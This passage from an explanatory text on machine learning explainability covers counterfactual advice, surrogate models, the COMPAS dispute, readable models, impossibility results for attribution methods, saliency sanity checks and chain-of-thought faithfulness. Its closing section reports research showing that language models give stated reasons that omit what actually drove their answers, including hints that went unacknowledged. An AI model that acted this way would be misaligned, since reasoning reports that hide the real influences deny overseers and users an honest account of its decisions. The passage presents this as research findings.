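One response is to show people several counterfactuals and let them choose. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes this as an admission that lenders may never fully know an applicant's circumstances. Rudin makes the related objection that the most useful counterfactual is the one the applicant could act on most easily. A lender rarely knows whether that means saving money or getting a better job, and the applicant may not know either until they try.

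### Advice that cannot work, and advice that works for the wrong reason

Some features can't change at all, and others change only indirectly. In one widely used credit dataset, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) treats age and number of dependents as fixed and lets the debt ratio change only through other features, such as income.

US lenders commonly explain a refusal by listing the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) shows that this list may not help the applicant get approved. For one person in the paper's data, SHAP picked out four features, each of which was either unchangeable or could not produce an approval by itself. The only two features that could were monthly income and having multiple credit lines, and SHAP listed neither. The paper instead scores each feature by the share of its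 possible changes that would flip the decision. On the loan model, the refused applicant's debt scores 1, while income and the landline score 0.

Some applicants can do nothing to get approved. Cheon and colleagues construct a case in which the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. A list of reasons that mentioned savings would lead an older applicant to save more, which would not change the decision.

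A change can also flip the decision without making the person any more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses the example of a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid by their symptoms. The easiest way to change its prediction may be to take cough drops, which have no effect on the infection. If the bank's model did rely on the landline, because people with steady incomes tend to have one, the easiest way for an applicant to change the decision might be to install one.

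Such advice can also stop working once enough people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring model that favours applicants who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Applicants can automate that activity, and when many do, it no longer counts in their favour after the model is retrained. In a simulation using college admissions data, the acceptance rate of applicants who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The researchers had set up the simulation so that gaming the model took less effort than real improvement, so a drop this large is possible but not necessarily typical. Advice restricted to the causes of good grades kept working, but giving it requires knowing those causes, and a lender may not know the equivalent causes for loan repayment.

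Wachter and colleagues meant counterfactuals both to advise people on how to get a better decision and to help them contest the one they received. These uses conflict because good advice leaves out race, age and anything else the person can't change, and someone contesting a decision often needs to know about those features.

### Stand-in models

A stand-in model is meant to cover all of a black box's decisions, whereas a counterfactual concerns only one. The analyst runs the black box on many inputs, records its outputs, and trains a small model, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules, to predict those outputs instead of the real outcomes. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models agree. LIME applies the same method to inputs close to a single case.

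The rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low, otherwise refuse" is a stand-in for the loan model with perfect fidelity. But among the past applicants described earlier, everyone with a steady income had a landline and no one else did. On their records, "approve if the applicant has a landline and low debt, otherwise refuse" also has perfect fidelity, though the model ignores landlines. An analyst could find the mistake by running the model on a made-up applicant with a landline, low debt and no steady income, but could not find it from the records alone.

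A stand-in model with high fidelity can also be used to mislead people about a black box's fairness. Many stand-ins may imitate the black box about equally well but differ in how fairly they treat two groups. Hinns and colleagues recount that researchers have trained stand-ins for both fidelity and fairness, producing a summary that looks faithful but is fairer than the model it describes.

### What COMPAS depends on

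A serious case of the landline problem involved COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its developer, then called Northpointe, computes the score from 137 questionnaire variables and keeps the formula secret. COMPAS was not built with machine learning, and its documentation suggests that the formula is fairly simple, so it is a black box only because the formula is secret.

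In 2016, ProPublica journalists tested COMPAS for racial bias using records from Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their use of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to predict the odds of an outcome. The outcome here was a medium or high score, and the features included race, age, sex, prior offences and whether the person later reoffended. With the other features held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. In the accompanying article, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

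Rudin objects that the regression is a stand-in for COMPAS, so its reliance on race does not show that COMPAS relies on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these records. If the regression captures their effect imperfectly, it will attribute some of the remaining effect to race, just as the landline could serve as a proxy for income.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to show that this had happened. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with nothing else raising their score. According to the company's documentation, these points should lie on a straight line, but they fell steeply up to about age 33 and more gently afterwards. The researchers subtracted this age curve and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with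 and without race as an input. Including race barely improved the predictions; for one method, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This reply has its own weaknesses. Rudin and colleagues fault ProPublica for assuming that the score depends linearly on age, but the published regression groups defendants into three age bands. The bands are still crude, since scores vary with age within each one and black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so a weaker version of the objection holds. Rudin and colleagues' own models are also stand-ins. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, some of which may correlate with race, and they say that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

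ProPublica's other main finding does not depend on a stand-in model. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Rudin and colleagues respond that a model using only age is just as unfair by that measure. People can debate what fairness means here without knowing the formula, but whether the formula uses race or close substitutes for it is a factual question that only the company can check.

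### Past cases and human concepts

An explanation can also avoid formulas by showing a loan officer the past applicants most similar to the current one, with their outcomes. Many professionals already reason from past cases this way. But which applicants count as similar depends on how distance between them is measured, and if that measure isn't the one the model uses, the cases illustrate the decision without explaining how the model reached it.

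Concept methods test whether a network uses an idea that people have a word for. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known one in 2018. To find out whether "striped" affects a network's "zebra" score, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and records how a layer of the network responds to each. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to find the direction that separates the two sets of responses. If shifting the responses to zebra pictures in that direction usually raises the zebra score, the network is sensitive to stripes. The method can test only concepts that someone thought to collect pictures of.

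### Models that people can read

All of these methods start with a model that no one can follow. Rudin's alternative is to train one that people can. For rearrest in Broward County, an algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
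3. Otherwise, if there are more than three priors, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

By Rudin's account, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. It looks like a rule of thumb, but the algorithm chose it from an enormous number of possible lists by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a further rule belongs in the list only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and part of Rudin's case is that better algorithms now do it in under a minute on data of this size.

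A scoring sheet works like the point systems that doctors use. In one that Rudin reproduces, a prisoner gets points for prior arrests and for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, gets 2 points, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. A judge can check the sum and see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge.

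Additive models are more flexible. They have the form

score = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where each g is a curve that training draws for one feature. The curve for age might fall, flatten and rise again, and a reader can look at it on a chart and know exactly what age contributes to any prediction. The bank's loan model doesn't quite fit this form, because its last term, 30AB, depends on two features at once. Later versions allow a limited number of such pairs and display each as a small grid.

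### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks were the most accurate. But another team had trained a rule-based model on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

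Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than others, because doctors knew they were in greater danger and admitted them, often straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that made them low-risk. The network had presumably learned the same pattern. The project could have removed asthma from the network's inputs, but Caruana and his colleagues worried about similar patterns that no one had spotted, so they chose a simpler model for use with patients.

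In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise interactions on pneumonia data and again found that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, because patients with asthma had received more intensive care. A history of heart disease or chest pain also appeared to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. The model was about as accurate as a random forest, and a doctor could delete or redraw one variable's misleading curve without changing the others.

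Testing on held-out patients would not have caught the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule improved predictions for them too. A post-hoc explanation might have caught it if someone had looked at the right patients. A truthful counterfactual for a high-risk patient might have read, absurdly, "If you had asthma, you would be low-risk." The readable model showed the asthma effect where any reviewer would look, but it took someone with medical knowledge to see that the effect was dangerous and a reason not to use the model.

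### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box on every input, it would be an equally good model, and no one would need the black box. So if the black box is still needed, its explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. Rudin concludes that organisations should use a readable model instead for high-stakes decisions.

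This argument works well against stand-ins, which are what Rudin means by explanations, but it does not apply to every post-hoc method. "With low debt, you would have been approved" is incomplete, but anyone who can run the bank's model can confirm that it is true. An exact Shapley value also correctly answers a precise question, though perhaps not the one the reader had in mind. The better objection to these methods is that they leave out too much and that someone has chosen what to leave out. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, add that post-hoc explanations can give people a false sense of control over a decision and so shift blame from the developers to them. They also call for interpretable systems.

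The argument would matter less if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth where features are meaningful, as in credit or criminal records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on the same data performed within 1% of each other, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants in a contest to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin conjectures that such results should be expected because limited data usually fits many different models almost equally well, and a large, varied set of good models probably includes a simple one.

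Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well readable models do on the same task. This requirement seems hard to object to, since an organisation that claims to need a black box should already have made the comparison.

### What readability costs

Recent benchmarks on tabular data partly support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But in *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark with 51 datasets, the additive model ranked below the best boosted trees and neural networks, and plain linear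 models ranked near the bottom. The two results are compatible because *TabArena* ranks models by how often they beat one another, not by how much. The most accurate model for tabular data is usually a black box, but the best readable model is often close behind. Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. A fraction of a percentage point of accuracy could be worth a lot to a large lender but might not justify a parole system that prisoners cannot check.

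In images and text, a single pixel or letter means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels is neither accurate nor informative. The leading models for both are all large neural networks. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for such data, but points to networks that are partly readable by design. One of them classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's throat, and adding up the similarities. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was derived from. The comparisons it shows are the ones it actually uses, but it has also learned what counts as similar, and a viewer who sees two throats side by side can't tell whether the network matched them on colour, texture or lighting.

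Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, make predictions in two steps. For a knee X-ray, one network rates features that radiologists have names for, such as bone spurs, and a simpler model then grades the arthritis from those ratings alone. A doctor can read the second step and correct a rating that looks wrong, but the step that finds bone spurs in the pixels is still a black box.

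## Proofs and laboratory tests of whether explanations are accurate

People depend on post-hoc explanations wherever part of a system is still a black box, and those explanations can be wrong or easy to misread. An applicant who learns that savings added 30 points to a credit score will probably conclude that saving more would raise it further. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores cannot guarantee that such conclusions are correct. In the earlier loan example, the refused applicant's debt scored 0 against the least favourable baseline, yet changing the debt reverses the decision.

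### The impossibility theorem

The theorem treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test about how a model behaves near one case. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with savings, and the alternative that it falls. Or the null might be that the score does not change when savings change, and the alternative that it does. The user sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis.

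Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case over all models that fit each hypothesis, so a way of reading attributions that works for most models but always fails for one scores zero. Their result is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

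Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. So does someone who always rejects the null hypothesis, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No way of reading the attribution can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Here, a method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

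The first assumption is that the feature can vary around the case and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the case and have a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

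The proof changes the model's behaviour far from the case the user wants explained. Suppose a lender's score depends only on savings, the applicant has €10,000, and the baseline is zero savings. In one model, the score rises steadily from 20 at zero savings to 50 at €10,000, and keeps rising. In another, it climbs from 20 to 60 at €5,000 and then falls by 2 points per €1,000, reaching 50 at €10,000. Completeness requires the method to attribute 30 points to savings in both models, because 50 − 20 = 30. But another €1,000 would raise the first score by 3 points and lower the second by 2. Models can also behave identically near the applicant and get different attributions. If a third model matched the first near €10,000 but gave a score of 50 at zero savings, the attribution to savings would be 0. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding features that the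 model ignores leaves the attribution to savings unchanged.

Trained models may not be so awkward, so Bilodeau and colleagues looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time for certain baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and found the true behaviour by trying 20 nearby values of a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular tasks. Every method was close to guessing on images, but this test changed one pixel at a time, and people usually use heatmaps to look at whole regions.

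Their remedy is to run the model on altered inputs. To check whether one feature matters, the user tries n random values of it and sees whether the output ever moves by more than ε. This never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the feature may move and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several features can change together, and in Bilodeau and colleagues' example with ten pixels, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. For the refused applicant, a single run with low debt is enough.

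The theorem also does not apply to methods that do not meet its assumptions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores parts of language models, proves that its scores are neither complete nor linear. This removes one reason to distrust the scores but is not evidence that they are accurate.

### When an explanation carries information

While Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether an attribution can settle one particular question, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked whether an explanation reveals anything at all about a model's other outputs. They start with the set of functions that the model could be, as far as the reader knows, such as all decision trees. From the decision, the reader can rule out every function that would have given this case a different output. From the explanation, the reader can then rule out those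 that would have had a different explanation.

An explanation is informative if the functions that remain can produce fewer combinations of outputs on a random sample of other cases, with some probability above zero. It is uninformative if every combination that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards, however large the sample. The results depend on how complex the model might be:

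| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP, interventional version | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor, a rule that most similar cases obey | A tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth; any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
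| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | A tree with a known maximum depth; a function with a limited slope if the new score is also given |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the closest | (no such result) | A tree of any depth or any continuous function |

A tree of unlimited depth can set aside a region so small that it contains only one sampled applicant. For any set of outputs the sampled applicants might get, some tree produces those outputs and still has the SHAP values the bank reported. Collecting SHAP values for more applicants does not help, because the result holds for any finite number of explanations.

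An ordinary counterfactual shows the model's decision at one point. The counterfactual closest to a refused applicant tells the reader about a whole region, because everyone nearer to the applicant must also be refused. Günther and colleagues say that practical search methods are not guaranteed to find the closest one.

One recommendation is to add information about the complexity of the model or the stability of the explanation. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that with a debt of €12,000 they would have scored 53, above the 50 needed for approval. The applicant still doesn't know whether they would be approved with a debt of €11,000. If the bank also guarantees that the score never changes by more than one point per €1,000 of debt, then any debt between €9,000 and €15,000 would pass, with everything else unchanged. The guarantee has to be true, and a large network's score may change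 too sharply for any true limit to be useful.

"Uninformative" has a strict meaning here. In an additive model, interventional SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, relative to its average. Günther and colleagues still class it as uninformative if the model's curves can be trees of unlimited depth, because a reader who sees one applicant's contribution for age may be unable to infer anything certain about people of other ages. A reader who considers such jagged curves unlikely might reasonably learn something from the explanation, but Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. The standard for being informative is very low, since an explanation only has to eliminate a few combinations, and they call it necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Their proofs cover only tabular data.

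Neither result rules out using explanations to explore data or find bugs. When LIME gave high scores to "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, someone could check that lead by deleting the word. Gradients can reliably show whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, and SHAP values are still a correct way to divide up the gap between a prediction and a stated baseline. The proofs matter most when a doctor or an applicant acts on an explanation without checking it. They apply even to honest providers, and researchers have shown that dishonest ones can build models whose standard explanations look harmless.

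### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

Proofs about all possible models do not show how well explanations describe the networks that people train. One simple laboratory test is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, the heatmap should change.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognises objects in photographs, randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output, and compared the resulting heatmaps with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared their heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

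Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same heatmaps even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In one example, a bird's outline was still visible after several stages of scrambling the weights, although the ranking of pixels by signed score stopped correlating with the original almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the picture itself shows through in the heatmap.

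Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any trained model, and its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. Someone who judges a heatmap by whether it outlines the bird could therefore approve one that has nothing to do with the network.

Later papers, including *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), disputed how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. In one experiment, networks learned to label only one of the two objects in specially made pictures, and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original tests and found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to random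 weights. Failing the test on one set of pictures therefore doesn't show that a method is inaccurate in general. Passing is also weak evidence of accuracy, because an inaccurate heatmap can change when the weights do.

### Planting a false cue

A more demanding test deliberately trains a network to rely on an irrelevant cue and checks whether explanations reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. To ensure that the networks had learned the cue, they kept only those that labelled other images "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time when the tag was added. They also tested a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays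 and photographs of dogs.

When the X-ray contained the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. The heatmaps mostly did not reveal when a network relied on the blur.

An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On such images, the heatmaps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak on the paper's own scale. So the heatmaps differed, but nothing in them pointed to an absent tag. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reported that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a network relies on a false cue, even if no one knows the cue in advance. The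 two findings are compatible, since a statistical comparison can use differences that mean nothing to a person.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who did not know about possible false cues never conclusively rejected the faulty classifiers, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only those shown a concept method, which tests for a named cue, rejected them.

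A later planted-cue experiment produced less favourable results for heatmaps. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, so it helped predict the animal. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and in the third on none. Networks from the first setting learned to use the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

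All five attribution methods gave watermarked areas about twice the average importance, even for networks trained without watermarks. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a cue or seen it equally on both animals explained at most 3%. The heatmaps again resembled the output of an edge detector. For some methods, storing the same pictures with dark pixels as high numbers instead of low ones made the watermarked area less important than average.

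This casts doubt on the best-known success of heatmaps, the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The classifier did rely on the tag, but when Clark and colleagues used the same heatmap method with the same settings, it highlighted watermarks whether or not the network relied on them. However, their measurements ignored the sign of each score, which was the part of Integrated Gradients that responded to scrambling in the 2018 tests. They also didn't test Grad-CAM or LIME. A network trained with watermarks on both animals may use the watermark to subtract it from the picture, so highlighting it isn't always false, but it would still mislead someone looking for a faulty cue.

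Other planted-cue results are more encouraging. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to associate a small white square in the corner of a picture with the label "automobile". In pictures with the square, the brightest point of the heatmap fell on it 96% of the time for gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also pointed to that corner in 92% of pictures without the square, which might lead a viewer to investigate what feature there could affect the network's predictions.

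Combining heatmaps from many images may work better than inspecting each one separately. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) added a watermark to some of the training images for a classifier of horses and zebras. When a quarter of the images had the watermark, it already ranked near the top of 12 image segments by average importance, although accuracy had changed by only 3.6%. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) also combines heatmaps, in this case to locate cues that people cannot see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray.

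### Removing the important features

Most real models have no planted cue, so faithfulness benchmarks often remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls, with a bigger fall counting as better. In two common versions described by Sarpong and Commey, "comprehensiveness" is the drop when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency" is the drop when only those features remain. They also warn about benchmarks that check whether an explanation's scores add up to the right total, since every complete method passes automatically.

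Removing a feature means replacing it with a baseline, so these tests depend on the choice of baseline, as attributions do. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice can change which attribution method scores best.

The altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so a fall in the output could come from their unfamiliarity rather than from the loss of important features. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2019 with the ROAR benchmark, which removes the features and then retrains the model. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random on it. But retraining means that the test measures a different model from the one that needed explaining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training models on inputs with missing parts from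 the start, so that such inputs are not unusual for them. The paper counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model was trained on.

Two recent tests suggest that attributions identify important features better than they show what those features do. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared models of similar accuracy and checked whether LIME and SHAP scores matched how the models responded to changes in their features. About 14% of the pairs to which the check applied failed it, and the paper concludes that the top features are right in most cases. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 features inside a language model and measured the effects. In the simpler of its two set-ups, SHAP scores correlated at 0.256 with the size of the effect and at −0.054 with its direction,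 and the second figure was indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier correlated at 0.41 with direction.

Some medical studies instead compare heatmaps with regions that experts have marked. In a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays by Saporta and colleagues, all seven heatmap methods located disease significantly worse than radiologists. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a small pilot study, Grad-CAM's regions overlapped well with marked parasites, scoring 0.79 for one species and 0.73 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither comparison directly measures faithfulness, because if a network relies on a stain at the edge of the slide, an accurate heatmap should highlight the stain instead of the parasite.

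### When methods disagree

Researchers can also compare explanations with each other, which doesn't require knowing the correct one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. Differing numbers did not count, since 24 of the 25 considered the numbers from different methods not directly comparable. By that standard, LIME, SHAP and the gradient agree about the approved loan applicant, because all three rank steady income first and low debt second.

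The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Four compare the top features in two explanations by counting how many appear in both, and how many of those have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of pairs in the same order.

One study compared six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings of the features. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored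 single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

More recent studies still find disagreement between explanation methods. In the malaria pilot, the regions that Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP highlighted had an average overlap of 0.58. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features in a credit model but put them in a different order. LIME's most important feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

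Explanation methods compute different quantities, so they can disagree without any of them being mistaken. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a useful warning that the model may be behaving irregularly, for instance where features interact or data are scarce. It treats agreement as evidence that a result is not an artefact of one technique. That is reasonable, but methods can share a weakness. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, all five methods highlighted the watermark, even for networks that had never learned to use it.

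Explanations can also differ between models that make the same decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model and found that the attributions differed even where the predictions agreed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, and includes a formal version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Suppose that applicants with a steady income always have a landline in a bank's data, and that two models are equally good, one using income and the other using the landline. A ranking of the two features must either change when the bank switches models or be wrong about one of them. It can avoid both problems only by leaving the two features unranked.

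Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs that disagreed, in 86% of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Averaging the rankings doesn't solve the problem either, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the result as "not the consensus of anything". If the dispute is about how the model's decision would change if one applicant had a different income or debt, the bank can settle it by running the model with that change.

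## Explanations of language models: stated reasons and internal analysis

Unlike a scoring formula, a language model can answer in fluent English when someone asks why it refused a loan. Suppose a bank gives each application, with its payslips and letters, to a language model, which recommends refusing one applicant and adds that their debt is too high for their income. The model produced that reason in the same way as the recommendation. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not guarantee that the stated reason matches the computation that led to the refusal. Lenders usually cite debt and income, and the model learned from text that people wrote, so it might well give that reason even if the applicant's postcode had led to the refusal.

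*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates the faithfulness of an explanation from its plausibility (whether readers find it coherent and understandable) and its utility (whether it helps them do what they need to do). Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, and a well-written reason, unlike a heatmap, doesn't look like something that needs interpreting.

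### Reasons before and after the answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model uses it as input, along with the question, when producing the answer. It can therefore be part of the computation, like figures on scrap paper. A justification requested afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, so at best it is an accurate report of how the model produced it.

Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that the model uses them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt to the chain of thought to the answer. A model can also go straight from the prompt to the answer, which makes the chain of thought a rationalisation even though it comes first. Researchers can test for this by editing the chain of thought. If the bank's model has written that debts equal 60% of income, a researcher can change the figure to 10% and let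 the model continue. If it still recommends refusal, that figure probably didn't matter. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models in 2023, cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. They found that how much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied substantially from task to task, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

Rationalisation also happens on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some models, when asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The likely cause is a bias towards "yes" or "no" that did not appear in the arguments. The rate reached 13% for one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet,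 which both write out long reasoning before they answer. The test detects only biases strong enough to cause a contradiction, so these figures probably understate how often stated reasons are wrong.

### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness plants a known influence and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
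3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Little else has changed, so the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Read the chain of thought in those cases and count how many acknowledge the hint.

If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 50/200, or 25%. The other 800 cases don't count because the hint had no effect to acknowledge. As further precautions, *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

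Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts, for example by suggesting an answer, and found that the bias changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought.

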